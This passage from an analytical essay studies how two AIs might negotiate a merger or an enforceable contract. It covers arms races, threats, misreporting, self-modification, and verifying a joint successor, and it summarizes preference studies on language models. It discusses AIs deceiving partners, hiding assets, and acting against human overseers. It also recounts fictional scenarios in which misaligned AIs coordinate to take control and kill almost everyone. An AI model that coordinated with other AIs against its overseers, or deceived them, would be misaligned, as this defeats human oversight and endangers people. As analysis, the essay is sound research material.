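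*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) implemented the rule in a simple program that moved an agent around a grid with two kinds of goal squares. The agent acted for two parties, called principals. One wanted it to reach a square marked 1 and believed that every move would work as intended. The other wanted it to reach a square marked 2 and believed that each move had a 20 percent chance of slipping in the wrong direction.

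When moves always worked, the agent first headed for a square marked 2. Each successful move multiplied the second principal's weight relative to the first's by 0.8. After eight successes, that relative weight had fallen to about a sixth of its starting value, and the agent turned toward a square marked 1. When moves could slip, the agent's first move slipped. The first principal had considered that impossible, so its weight dropped to zero and stayed there.

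Desai and colleagues also estimated how each losing principal would have rated its prospects along the way, using 100 simulated runs from each position. The second principal's expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. The researchers worry that a party in this position might be tempted to end the cooperation. The experiment used one small grid, and its principals were only sets of assumptions in a program. It therefore confirms that the rule works as derived but can't show how a real loser would behave.

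A full merger avoids this danger because neither A nor B keeps its old goal, so neither objects when that goal loses weight. The danger remains if they keep their old goals and only share ownership of an agent.

In reply to Critch's result, Dai said that AIs able to merge would use decision procedures that are "closed under" merging, meaning that merging two such agents produces another of the same kind. Researchers already look for procedures that an agent able to rewrite itself would not want to replace, and Dai proposed extending that test to mergers. He suspected that updateless decision theory might already pass. An agent that follows this theory chooses a complete policy based on its original prior and keeps to it whatever it later learns. Dai said he hadn't spent much time on the question. Like Critch, he set aside uncertainty about mathematical facts that an agent hasn't yet worked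 out.

Critch's construction gives this suspicion some support. His merged agent behaves exactly like a single agent that is unsure which of two worlds it lives in. In one world, A's beliefs are accurate and A's utility function is the right one to maximize, and in the other, the same is true of B's. The starting weights are the agent's initial probabilities for the two worlds, and they shift through ordinary updating on evidence. The agent can merge with a third agent by simply adding a third world, and Critch notes that players can combine one after another in any order. He admits that the two worlds are a fiction, since nothing in reality ties the truth of A's beliefs to the worth of A's goals.

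This construction resolves the safe example but not the paperclips and staples example. The two AIs in the second example agree on every probability, so no observation shifts their weights. They still need a lottery that their successor can't abandon when the odds change.

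## Hold-up over the terms of the merger

Once a full merger takes effect, it ends hold-up between two AIs because no separate parties remain to bargain with each other. But the AIs have to agree on a combined objective before then, while they still want different things. During that negotiation, each can hold out for better terms, and the bargaining covers everything they own.

Suppose the terms require the merged agent to spend a fixed share of its net output on A's original goal and the rest on B's. Fixed shares avoid the problem that maximizing a weighted sum of linear utilities gives everything to one side.

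### Merging before or after the investment

In the example with one investor, A invests 2 without a merger and nets 4, while B gets 8. If they merge before A invests, the merged agent invests 4 and nets 16, which is 4 more than their combined total without a merger. Splitting that gain equally gives A 6 and B 10.

B gets more because it could hold up A if they didn't merge. Without the merger, B would have taken 8 from the return on A's investment, so B won't join for less than 8. The merger removes the underinvestment, but B keeps the advantage it would have had from hold-up.

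Now suppose A has to invest before they agree to merge, and they then split the return equally. A is back in its original position, so it invests 2. The merged agent takes over an investment half the ideal size, and the surplus is 12 again.

A could wait to invest until the merger is settled. Before subtracting any loss from the delay, A would net 6 instead of 4, and the pair together would gain 4. Waiting is itself an investment, because A alone bears the loss from the delay but has to share the gain. A will wait if the delay reduces its payoff by less than 2. If the delay would reduce it by 3, A invests at once, although the pair would have been 1 better off if it had waited.

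This hold-up problem affects AIs that already deal with each other, because an AI that hasn't yet met its partner can't have built anything that is useful only with that partner. It may still have put a lot of resources into its own strength.

### Spending on strength

In Alexander's value handshake, each side's values count in proportion to its power. If AIs expect such terms, each has a reason to become more powerful before the talks. *Bargaining versus Fighting* (Skaperdas, 2006) describes how economists model this. Two sides first decide how much to spend on arms, or on lawyers in a legal dispute. They then either fight or settle, and their earlier spending affects the settlement. In the most common version, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending.

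Let A spend a on strength and B spend b, and let their shares of the 16 follow the same rule. A then nets

16a/(a + b) − a.

One more unit of strength raises A's part of the 16 by 16b/(a + b)² and costs 1, so A stops where 16b/(a + b)² = 1. B stops where 16a/(a + b)² = 1. Both conditions can hold only if a = b, which reduces each to 16/(4a) = 1, so each side spends 4. They split the 16 equally, as they would have if both had spent the same small amount, and each nets 8 − 4 = 4. The contest wastes 8 of the 16 and leaves the pair with 8, compared with 12 if they had never tried to merge. B bears this entire loss of 4, because A nets 4 either way.

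The calculation assumes that both sides need the same resources to build a given amount of strength, and that strength has no other use. The two sides choose their spending at the same time, and neither minds risk. As Skaperdas also assumes, they can't make an enforceable agreement to spend less.

The most doubtful assumption is that the merger will go ahead on whatever shares result. If B could refuse and go back to dealing with A as before, it would spend nothing on strength, reject any share below 8, and do better than in the contest. The assumption makes more sense if refusal would lead to war or the seizure of B's assets.

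Suppose instead that both sides are guaranteed what they would have had without a merger, and relative spending decides only who gets the extra 4. In this kind of contest each side spends a quarter of the prize, so each spends 1. A nets 5 and B nets 9, for a total of 14. The contest always wastes half of what the two sides compete for, so this merger is worth having if they compete for less than 8 of the 16.

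The rule of division matters as well. Skaperdas considers rules that mix relative spending with an equal split, so that A's share is

g·a/(a + b) + (1 − g)/2,

where g measures how much strength counts. The same calculation as before shows that each side spends 4g.

| How much strength counts (g) | Each side spends | Each side nets | The pair nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 7 | 14 |
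| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Skaperdas points out that such a rule can arise from the threat of war. If a war would leave the winner with only a fraction g of the resource, and the two sides share equally what they save by not fighting, the division follows this formula. If war would destroy three quarters of the resource, g is 0.25 and each side spends only 1, because extra strength would gain it little. Two AIs that could do each other terrible damage might therefore waste less before merging than two that couldn't.

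*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) compares several bargaining rules in a model where two sides divide land. Under the "split-the-surplus" rule, each side gains equally over what it would expect from fighting. Under the "equal sacrifice" rule, each side gives up the same amount from the most it could hope to get. Two identical sides are better off under equal sacrifice than under split-the-surplus because they buy fewer guns. Under equal sacrifice, buying a gun uses up resources and so lowers the most the buyer could hope to get. Under split-the-surplus, both sides share the cost of the gun, but only the buyer gains from it.

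This ranking can fail when the sides are very different or the stakes are low. It also depends on diminishing returns to land. In the example with 16 to divide, B gains every unit that A loses, so the two rules give the same division. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, which adds trade to this kind of model, reports that the Nash bargaining solution always leads to some arming. If the gains from trade are large, at least one of the other rules allows peace with no arms.

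Anbarci and colleagues conclude that norms against threats can save resources, even when all parties stay armed. Two AIs about to merge could adopt such a norm, but the stronger one would have to accept a rule that gives its strength less weight.

### Merging without the arms race

In the comments on *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a post on cooperation between AIs, one participant argues that if a war would destroy resources worth X, a benevolent AI should merge with a paperclip maximizer and spend X/2 on paperclips. If it could turn the other AI off without using any resources, it should do that instead. Another participant objects that this gives the paperclip maximizer a reason to build defenses or weapons until turning it off would take resources worth X/2, which would lead to an arms race and possibly a war.

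The first participant replies that the paperclip maximizer "doesn't need to invest anything", because both AIs can predict what each would lose by racing, agree on terms that reflect this prediction, and merge at once.

The contest shows what such terms might look like. Suppose strength costs B twice as much as it costs A. In a race, each would spend about 3.56, and A would win two thirds of the 16 and B one third. After spending, A would net about 7.11 and B about 1.78. If they skip the race and share the saving equally, A gets 10.67 and B gets 5.33. These are the same shares of the 16 that the race would have produced, but neither side spends anything on weapons.

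For this to work, both AIs have to know how many resources each needs to build strength. If B could convince A that it needed as few as A does, B would get 8 instead of 5.33. The race also has to be what would really happen if talks failed, and the AIs have to be able to merge faster than either can arm. If they agreed to merge next year and B built no strength in the meantime, under the standard formula A could take everything by building a tiny amount.

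Even if all this holds, the reply covers only spending that would come after the AIs meet. Its author gives the example of a paperclip maximizer with a button that can destroy half of the other side's utility, and says the merged AI would then give paperclips a higher priority. An AI that expects to meet others would therefore gain by building such a button in advance. Settling the terms later cannot undo that spending, just as it cannot undo A's productive investment.

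Another participant doubts that the AIs would know enough, and cites the political scientist James Fearon, who concluded that rational states go to war essentially because they have private information or because they can't commit to a bargain. An AI that wants a larger share has a reason to exaggerate its strength or its willingness to fight.

Participants suggest two ways around this hold-up. The AIs could fight a simulated war, or a real one in 1 percent of the universe, after committing to accept the result. Or, if A claims a hidden advantage, B could commit to giving A more if an agreed procedure confirms the claim. The second idea faces fairly strong objections. A helps B prepare for the advantage by mentioning it. If B has to show its code to make the promise believable, it gives up its secrets. And the advantage might be a way of cheating on commitments. One participant concludes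 that the AIs would need a neutral arbiter in control of all the relevant resources, which means they would have to build something close to the merged AI before they could negotiate.

The defender of immediate merger concedes that bargaining between AIs is very hard and will probably involve deception. The claim that AIs would merge without an arms race is best read as describing what ideally rational and well-informed agents would do.

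### Threats and the disagreement point

An AI can also improve its terms without spending anything by changing what will happen if the talks fail. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his earlier bargaining theory to situations where threats matter. In the model, as Abreu and Pearce (2007) summarize it in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, each player first chooses a threat, and the two threats together determine the disagreement point. The players then divide the gains according to the Nash bargaining solution.

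If 16 is to be divided and the disagreement payoffs are d_A and d_B, the solution gives A

8 + (d_A − d_B)/2.

With disagreement payoffs of 4 and 8, A gets 6, as before. Only the difference between the payoffs matters, so a threat is worth making if carrying it out would hurt the other side more than the side making it.

If A threatens to invest nothing unless B merges, carrying out the threat would make A lose 4 and B lose 8. Both disagreement payoffs therefore fall to zero, and A's share of the 16 rises from 6 to 8. If B instead threatened sabotage that would make A lose 3 and B lose 1, the disagreement payoffs would be 1 for A and 7 for B, and B's share would rise from 10 to 11.

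In Nash's model, neither side carries out its threat, so the total stays at 16. Anbarci and colleagues note that their own model differs because acquiring the means to threaten reduces the total. In practice, an AI may have to spend resources to get a weapon, but can then threaten to use it without spending more.

But B has reason to ignore A's threat to invest nothing, because if the talks failed, A would do better to invest 2 and net 4. In Nash's model, players must carry out the threats they chose. *Commitments to threat strategies in Nash bargaining* (1993) observes that such commitment is voluntary in principle, and extends the model to let players decide whether to commit.

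Spending early can make a threat more believable. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, illustrates this with nuisance suits, meritless lawsuits that people bring in the hope of a settlement. A plaintiff who has already paid the lawyer has less to lose by going to court. So although sunk spending weakens A when the return depends on B's help, it strengthens A when it reduces what A would still have to spend to carry out a threat.

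Reputation can take the place of a formal commitment. In Abreu and Pearce's model, two equally patient players go on interacting while they bargain, and each has a small chance of being a type that follows a fixed strategy. A rational player can imitate such a type. When the chance of meeting a real one is very small, a player can secure almost its payoff from Nash's threat game by demanding that share throughout and carrying out its threat until the other side gives in. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce say that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in such long games than in Nash's original setting. The result supports Nash's solution more for AIs that deal with each other for a long time before merging than for AIs that meet and merge quickly.

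### Accepting a poor share

A causal decision theorist, which chooses actions only by their expected effects, is vulnerable to the committed demands that Kokotajlo describes. Suppose B has irrevocably committed to accepting no less than 11.9 of the 16. A can merge and get 4.1 or refuse and get 4, so it merges if it is a causal decision theorist.

In ordinary business, A might refuse such demands to discourage future ones. But if A is about to shut down in favor of a joint successor, it has no future deals in which a reputation could help it. The merged agent will then permanently devote 4.1 to A's goal.

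A policy of rejecting lopsided offers would protect A only if A adopted it before B committed. If A adopted it afterwards, A would just lose the last 0.1.

### Misreporting

Even without threats, a merger can fail because one side doesn't know what the other would accept. Suppose A's fallback is still 4, but B's is either 8 or 11, with equal odds, and only B knows which. The merger is worth 16, which is more than their combined fallbacks in either case. If the AIs agreed to split the gain equally, based on the fallbacks they report, a B with a fallback of 8 would claim 11 and receive 11.5 instead of 10.

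Suppose A can make one final offer. If it offers B 11, B will always accept, leaving A with 5. If it offers 8, B will accept half the time. A gets 8 if B accepts and 4 if B refuses, for an average of 6. So A offers 8, and half the time a worthwhile merger doesn't happen.

Here a fixed 5-11 split would solve the problem, though A would like it less. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that in some situations no procedure can. Their theorem concerns the sale of one indivisible item. Buyer and seller each know their own valuation but only the probabilities of the other's. The two valuations are independent, and their possible ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure that a sale is worthwhile. Both care only about their expected gain, both may walk away, and no outsider adds money. Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can guarantee a sale every time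 the buyer values the item more than the seller does. If each valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, even the best procedure leads to a sale only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25, and it loses about 16 percent of the possible gains.

A merger resembles such a sale if one AI gives up its independence in return for a share. But the theorem doesn't apply if everyone knows that a merger is worthwhile by a wide enough margin, because some fixed division will then suit both sides whatever each privately knows. It also doesn't apply if each AI can reliably inspect the other.

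However, an AI may not want to be inspected. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves the castle alone if it knows the castle is strong, destroys it if it knows the castle is weak, and only raids the fields if it is unsure. An AI that can't lie will announce when its castle is strong, so the attacker can infer weakness from silence and destroys the castle half the time. If the attacker knows the AI can lie, it stays unsure and only raids the fields, which may be better for the AI on average. Likewise, an AI with little bargaining power may prefer to merge with a partner who is unsure how much it has.

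Lying about one's goals is riskier than lying about one's strength, which affects only each AI's share. Suppose the paperclip AI pretends to dislike thumbtacks so that it can demand compensation for each one. If the successor's objective includes this false dislike, the successor will act on it and may give up real paperclips to avoid thumbtacks.

### Changing oneself to get better terms

An AI could adopt a different utility function instead of pretending to have one. Miller and colleagues argue that an AI would do this if it expected the change to serve its old utility function better. This usually requires that the AI cares how others treat it and that they can at least partly observe the change. In their example, two agents must split $100 and get nothing if they disagree. If one would find any amount below $80 extremely painful, the other will probably let it have $80. If both have changed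 themselves in this way, both get nothing.

In the merger example, the other side's fallback limits such demands. B can get 8 without merging, so if A insisted on 80 percent of the 16, the two would remain separate. But A could make itself unwilling to accept less than 7.9, and if B had made no such change, A would get 7.9 instead of 6. B could similarly hold out for 11.9. If both do this, their demands total 19.8, more than the 16 available, so the merger fails and they lose the gain of 4.

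The change can also do harm after the merger. If the successor's objective includes A's altered utility function, the successor may use a lot of resources to avoid even a small risk that A's share will fall below 7.9.

An AI also can't easily protect itself by refusing all blackmail. Miller and colleagues ask how a demand for $80 differs in kind from a reasonable request for $50, or from a barista's refusal to hand over a coffee without payment. They deliberately leave open which decision theory such an AI would use, and say we should be very uncertain about how it would change itself.

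Another example shows that an AI can lose its original goal over two negotiations, even though it agrees to each change. A paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer agree to give each goal half the weight. They then meet a powerful AI that likes thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its values. Suppose war would leave 100 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks, while joining would produce 250 thumbtacks and no paperclips. With equal weights, joining scores 125 and war scores 100, so both AIs adopt the powerful AI's values, and the former paperclip maximizer ends up opposed to paperclips.

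The paperclip AI could have insisted in the first deal that no later change may leave it worse off by its original goal. But Miller and colleagues point out that partners trust an AI less if its old goals still control what it may become. The AI and its partners would therefore have to bargain over a clause protecting paperclips as well.

### Bargaining and enforcement

In the comments on *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai and Vladimir Slepnev, another writer on cooperation between AIs, disagreed about what stops people from cooperating. Slepnev thought the main obstacle was deciding how to divide the benefits, and asked why AIs would find that any easier. Dai thought the larger obstacle was usually enforcement. Employees of a large company would all gain if everyone stopped shirking and building personal empires, but nobody can enforce such a deal. Academics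 could likewise agree to reward work on the most important problems, but an agreement to reward publication is much easier to enforce.

Slepnev's examples were two children fighting over a toy, a couple arguing over the dishes, and war. He partly answered his own question by suggesting that war happens only when the two sides lack common knowledge of who would win, so AIs that are better at establishing that knowledge should fight less.

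Dai replied that this assumes enforcement. Suppose everyone knows that country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9, and that a war would cost each side $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die instead. But A could attack anyway if it lost the roll, which would raise B's overall chance of being conquered from 0.9 to 0.99, so B would do better to refuse the die.

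The merger example contains both problems. The 8 units wasted on strength are mostly an enforcement problem, since an enforceable ban on arming would save them. But if A insists on 7.9 and B insists on 11.9, they won't merge, however well they can enforce a deal. Better ways to commit may even make this outcome more likely, because an AI can use them to bind itself to a demand as well as to a promise.

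Dai is probably right about large companies. But his argument makes bargaining relatively more important for AIs, because he expects them to enforce agreements easily. He suggested that AIs with direct access to their own utility functions might use formal bargaining rules, though he admitted that he hadn't thought about it much. An AI with such access would know what it wants, but the other side would still need a reason to believe its report.

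### The price of a company

Two companies can avoid the bargaining that Dai counts among the costs of trading by merging, but first they have to agree on a price for the merger. Coase disputes Klein's account of Fisher's refusal to build in Flint, but if Klein is right, hold-up shifted to the negotiation over that price.

Grossman and Hart's model leaves out hold-up over the terms of the merger, because the managers agree on both ownership and price before either invests. In the two-investor example where B's investment yields 2 per unit, most of the price compensates B for what it gives up, and only about 0.8 is open to bargaining. If B had to invest before they agreed on the price, it would choose its investment partly to get a better price.

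Owners who sell a company can spend the money on whatever they like, and if they sell for too little, they can still earn more elsewhere. But an AI that hands everything to a joint successor and shuts down gets only its share of what the successor does. If it accepted too little because its partner was bluffing, no one is left who would want to renegotiate.

Owners can also compare an offer with the market price of their shares or look for a rival bidder, options that two AIs meeting alone don't have. These options help less when hold-up is a serious danger, because a company whose plants suit only one customer is unlikely to attract many other buyers.

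## Verifying a merger, and enforceable contracts as the alternative

An AI that hands everything to a joint successor and shuts down can't correct a mistake afterwards, so it first needs good evidence that the successor will pursue the agreed objective. But a method that supplies such evidence might also let two AIs check each other's promises. An AI whose partner can't break its promises has much less to fear from hold-up, so both might keep their own goals and skip the merger.

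### Joint construction

In the joint construction that Dai adapted from Tim Freeman, A and B agree on an objective and on the code of a successor. They build the successor from scratch where both can inspect every part, and they hand over their assets only after checking the finished machine. Neither side has the new machine to itself, so neither can easily add a hidden switch that would later replace the program. If they instead used a machine that A already owned, B could never rule out such a switch.

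B can learn what code the successor runs by watching its construction, but B also has to know what that code will do, which is the harder part for today's AIs. A neural network's code is fairly short, and its behavior comes mostly from billions of numbers adjusted in training. B could watch every one of those numbers being loaded into the machine and still not know which goal the network will pursue.

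If A is more capable than B, it might propose a design with a deliberate flaw that B can't find, such as a goal that changes once the successor controls enough resources. B could insist on writing the design itself, since A should be able to check B's work, but the successor would then probably be less capable.

B could also cheat when transferring its assets. Dai's design protects A if B hands over nothing, but protects it less if B hands over nine tenths of its machines and hides the rest. The hidden machines keep their old goal and can later hold up the successor. To rule this out, A would have to search everything B owns, but joint construction was supposed to make inspecting B's existing machines unnecessary.

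### Whether anyone can isolate an AI's values

Dai's formula averages two utility functions, so the two AIs have to find those functions first. In reply to Dai's 2019 argument, the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that an AI might behave as if it maximized a utility function, yet encode that function in a neural network in a form that is difficult to write down. He also thought that AIs might find coordination much harder than people do. Another critic suggested that AIs may have no explicit utility functions at all, in which case proposing that AIs merge them is little better than proposing that humans do so.

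Dai answered that the AIs could isolate the parts of their networks that encode their values and build something that optimizes a weighted average of those parts' outputs, without writing anything down. He admitted that they would probably also have to look inside the parts to set the weights. If an AI's values were too entangled with the rest of its network to isolate, he expected it to lose out to AIs of nearly equal intelligence with separable values, because those could merge and coordinate better.

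Dai also expects AIs that repeatedly improve themselves to end up with a stable, explicit representation of their values, which would protect them from drift and manipulation. Even without such a representation, two AIs could negotiate and build a successor whose values are a compromise. He suggests that the nearest human equivalent is having and raising children together.

The argument from competition works only if merging gives an AI a large advantage over its alternatives. If entangled AIs can get most of the same benefit from contracts, they won't lose out by not merging. The comparison with children also weakens the case for merging. Dai argued that one check during construction replaces years of monitoring, but it is hard to see what two AIs would check a loosely specified compromise against.

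### What researchers have found in language models

Experiments on language models now bear on this dispute, though none of them tried to merge two models' goals. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each question in both orders and fitted a utility function to the answers. In their statistical model, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the chance of choosing x over y is

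Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If x's average is higher by 1 and each variance is one half, the language model picks x about 84 percent of the time.

Such a function fits well only if the choices are consistent. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The researchers also trained probes, simple formulas that predict a quantity from a network's internal activity. In larger models, the probes accounted for the choices almost as well as the fitted utilities. When answering open-ended questions, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

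This is good evidence for Dai's side, because it suggests that something like a utility function exists in these networks and that outsiders can partly read it. But the choices were hypothetical. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out, or at least begin, the tasks they chose. Cycles in choices between questions again became rarer as capability rose (correlation −0.67). But some models mostly picked whichever option was in a certain position. Without the six that did this most, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was −0.43, which could easily be chance among 14 models. For professional tasks, the same exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25.

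The wording of a choice can also affect which option an AI picks. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), rewording a choice without changing its logic raised the share of responses picking one option from 4.3 to 68.8 percent, over 3,280 responses in total. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compared 30 models' choices between short-term and long-term options under eight descriptions of the situation. Some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points, while others' barely changed. If an AI's preferences depend on the description, two AIs that want to merge also have to bargain over which description brings out their real preferences.

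A consistent ranking may also have little influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models' choices and correctly predicted 94.4 percent of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked the models for essays, translations and other writing, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Blind AI judges preferred work done for a high-ranked outcome over work done for a low-ranked one 51.2 percent of the time, no better than chance. Work that followed a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8 percent of its comparisons, so the models could do better. Offers to fund something harmful made the work worse, so the models did not ignore the offers altogether. A partner that studied only such a model's choices would learn its ranking but not whether the ranking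 motivates it.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used probes on the internal activity of two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, to predict their utilities for new tasks, with correlations of about 0.87 and 0.94. In Gemma, they also moved the chance of choosing a task from about 1 percent to about 99 percent by adding the probe's direction to the network's activity for one task and subtracting it for the other. The same technique had no comparable effect on Qwen.

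Dai's proposal to isolate the relevant parts needs more than this. Gilg and colleagues found several independent directions that all tracked preferences, so there is no single part to isolate. The probes' readings also depended on which character the model was playing. When a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, the probe rated harmful tasks above harmless ones. Probes did not transfer at all between the ordinary Qwen assistant and a version fine-tuned to be a sadist. If B inspects a successor while it plays one character, B may learn little about how the successor will behave as another.

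A correlation of 0.87 also leaves about a quarter of the variation in utilities unexplained. This matters little for predicting ordinary choices, but it could matter a lot if a successor searches all possible outcomes for the highest score, because the search would tend to find outcomes that the probe overrates.

Someone also has to put the agreed objective into the successor, and the results on this are mixed. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to share the preferences of a simulated assembly of citizens, which reduced its political bias and carried over to new situations. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes a check more like the one B would want. The researchers trained an open model to have a chosen attitude to risk, then measured that attitude on choices the model had not seen in training, and the result was close to the target. But an attitude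 to risk is far simpler than the goals of a whole agent. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the preferences inferred from models' behavior differed from the intended ones and predicted new choices better. Ngo's doubt therefore holds for current models, while Dai's prediction about much more advanced ones remains untested.

### A merger in fiction

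The most detailed account of two AIs building a joint successor is a work of fiction, *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and others. In one of its two endings, an American AI called Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart both have goals their makers did not intend. By 2029 the two countries have armed themselves heavily, and the AIs propose a peace deal in which a new AI, Consensus-1, replaces them both. They design it and its hardware together, and governments believe it will serve both nations. International monitors confirm the handover by watching America replace the chips that ran Agent-5, but they do not check the new AI's goals. Consensus-1 carries out a compromise between the two AIs' own goals, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

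In the story, Agent-4 has a jumble of conflicting drives and can't say which are its real goals. It avoids having to extract its values by giving its successor, Agent-5, the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, and leaves the details for later. A joint successor could likewise have the goal of giving A and B what they want, without containing a full description of what that is. But someone would then have to decide what A wants in each new case, and whoever decides could hold up the successor, much as the paperclip AI's makers could if they alone decided what counts as a paperclip.

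In an appendix, the authors say that building an AI bound to a compromise is impossible today but will be easy once people know how to align superintelligent AIs, because anyone who can align an AI to a written specification can align it to a treaty. They expect switching to such an AI to remain tricky, since each side has to confirm that the other is really switching too.

They argue that the process nevertheless discourages cheating. Suppose each side has 100 units of computing infrastructure, and 30 percent of each now runs the new AI. A side that defects keeps 70 units and has to fight its own converted 30 as well as the other side's 100. A defector's odds get steadily worse as the replacement goes on. They concede that both sides could easily hide datacenters, but once the new AI runs on most of a country's machines, it will use them to search for the hidden ones.

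Unequal strength makes this less reassuring. A side with 300 units facing one with 100 would be stronger than its combined opponents until a third of its own machines had been converted. Still, it could have attacked on better terms before the replacement began, so the process gives it no new reason to defect. The calculation treats computing infrastructure as fighting strength and assumes the converted machines are loyal to the treaty. If A has hidden a flaw in the successor's design, they may side with A.

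### Objections and a lottery instead

In the 2025 post *AI-2027 Response*, Gatlen accepts that the two AIs would have reason to cooperate but doubts they could carry out this deal. A lead of a few months might make Agent-5 so much more capable that the Chinese AI couldn't tell whether the successor's design was honest. The Chinese AI would then have to demand better terms to make up for the risk, perhaps better than Agent-5 would grant. Gatlen compares this to the lemon problem in economics, in which buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones won't pay a good car's price.

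The worked example shows how mistrust can block a merger even when the stronger side is honest. Without a merger, B would get 8 and A would get 4, so A will concede at most 12 of the merged total of 16. If B expects to get nothing from a rigged successor and puts the chance of one above a third, it will refuse even 12. A full merger also takes in B's other assets. If those are worth 92, B is risking 100 to gain at most 4, and it will refuse if it puts the chance of a rigged successor above about 4 percent.

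Gatlen also doubts that the AIs could extract their values in time, because an AI's values seem to be fused with its whole architecture. Gatlen estimates a 90.1 percent chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract and transplant its own values accurately, but labels the figure as intuition. Any long delay would be dangerous for the two AIs, since human overseers might become suspicious or someone might build a more capable AI.

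Gatlen suggests that the AIs might prefer a lottery. Suppose open conflict has a 50 percent chance of destroying both, a 40 percent chance of leaving Agent-5 in control, and a 10 percent chance of leaving the Chinese AI in control. They could agree instead to delete the Chinese AI with probability 80 percent and Agent-5 with probability 20 percent. Each doubles its chance of taking control, and they avoid mutual destruction. Nobody has to extract or combine any values, because the winner keeps its own.

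Odds of 80-20 preserve the four-to-one ratio that the AIs would face in a conflict, but both would accept other odds too. Agent-5 gains from any chance above 40 percent and the Chinese AI from any chance above 10 percent, so they would still have to bargain. Gatlen recognizes a worse difficulty, which is ensuring that the loser is deleted without giving either AI the power to delete the other early. Dai's example of two countries rolling a die instead of fighting had the same weakness. A jointly built device could draw the number and carry out the deletion, and it would be much easier to inspect than a new mind. But it would need control over every copy of both AIs, and either AI might have hidden one.

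### A treaty with an AI to enforce it

In a later fictional scenario, written with the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, three AIs agree to divide outer space. The Chinese AI gets half, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and an American AI that is loyal to its makers gets a quarter. Together they design a new AI, again called Consensus-1, to enforce the division. All three keep running and keep their own goals, so this is a contract rather than a merger, and Consensus-1 acts as the court.

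Enforcement in the story requires Consensus-1 to run on most of the world's AI chips, and factories need nearly a year to make chips that will run nothing else. Until then, governments shut down about 90 percent of AI computing power and cut the cables between many of the remaining chips, so that inspectors can confirm that nobody is training a stronger AI. Verifying this enforcer is also as hard as verifying a merged agent would be. Even at the end, the AIs are not entirely sure that they have built their agreement into Consensus-1 correctly.

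The author first tried an ending without Consensus-1 but ran into problems, and isn't sure whether they reflect a real feature of such conflicts or a lack of imagination. The story also has an arrangement that doesn't require the AIs to read each other's values. Before the treaty, two of them work together inside one company, and each stays honest because neither could seize power without the other. But either would betray the other once it became strong enough alone.

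### Promises between programs

If A and B can verify an entire successor, they can probably verify something much simpler, such as a program that commits B to cooperate on one project. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analyzed games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program reads the other's code and then moves. Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and betrays otherwise.

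If both players submit this program, both cooperate and get 3. A player that submits anything else is betrayed and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. He proved that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against the other's most hostile play. Because this program requires an exact copy, one stray character in the code would end the cooperation, but later researchers have designed programs that can cooperate with differently written ones.

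Such programs could remove the hold-up in the worked example. A's program pays B a fee of 10 and invests 4. B's program cooperates at no further charge if A's program does this. A then nets 6 and B gets 10, the same as if they had merged before the investment and split the gain equally. Neither has changed its goal or handed over anything it owns beyond the fee. Tennenholtz's theorem allows many other divisions, so the two still have to bargain over the fee.

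The theory assumes that B will run the program it shows. Joint construction could make that true on a small scale. A and B could build a machine that controls only the assets in their project and carries out the agreed program, with no goals of its own to inspect. They could also build it to rule out renegotiation, so that penalties human parties would later cancel become credible. Without merging, A and B could therefore get much of the protection against hold-up that Dai's technology offers.

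### Gaps in the contract and in the objective

A and B can't foresee everything, even if they can read each other's code. If the power plant and the coal mine had both run on programs that they could inspect, neither program would have covered ash, and the mine could still have held up the plant when they renegotiated.

A merged agent can compare the extra cost of digging low-ash coal with the saving at the plant and choose the better option by its objective, without needing a contract clause about ash. This is the main advantage a merger still has over an enforceable contract, and its value depends on how often situations arise that contracts don't cover.

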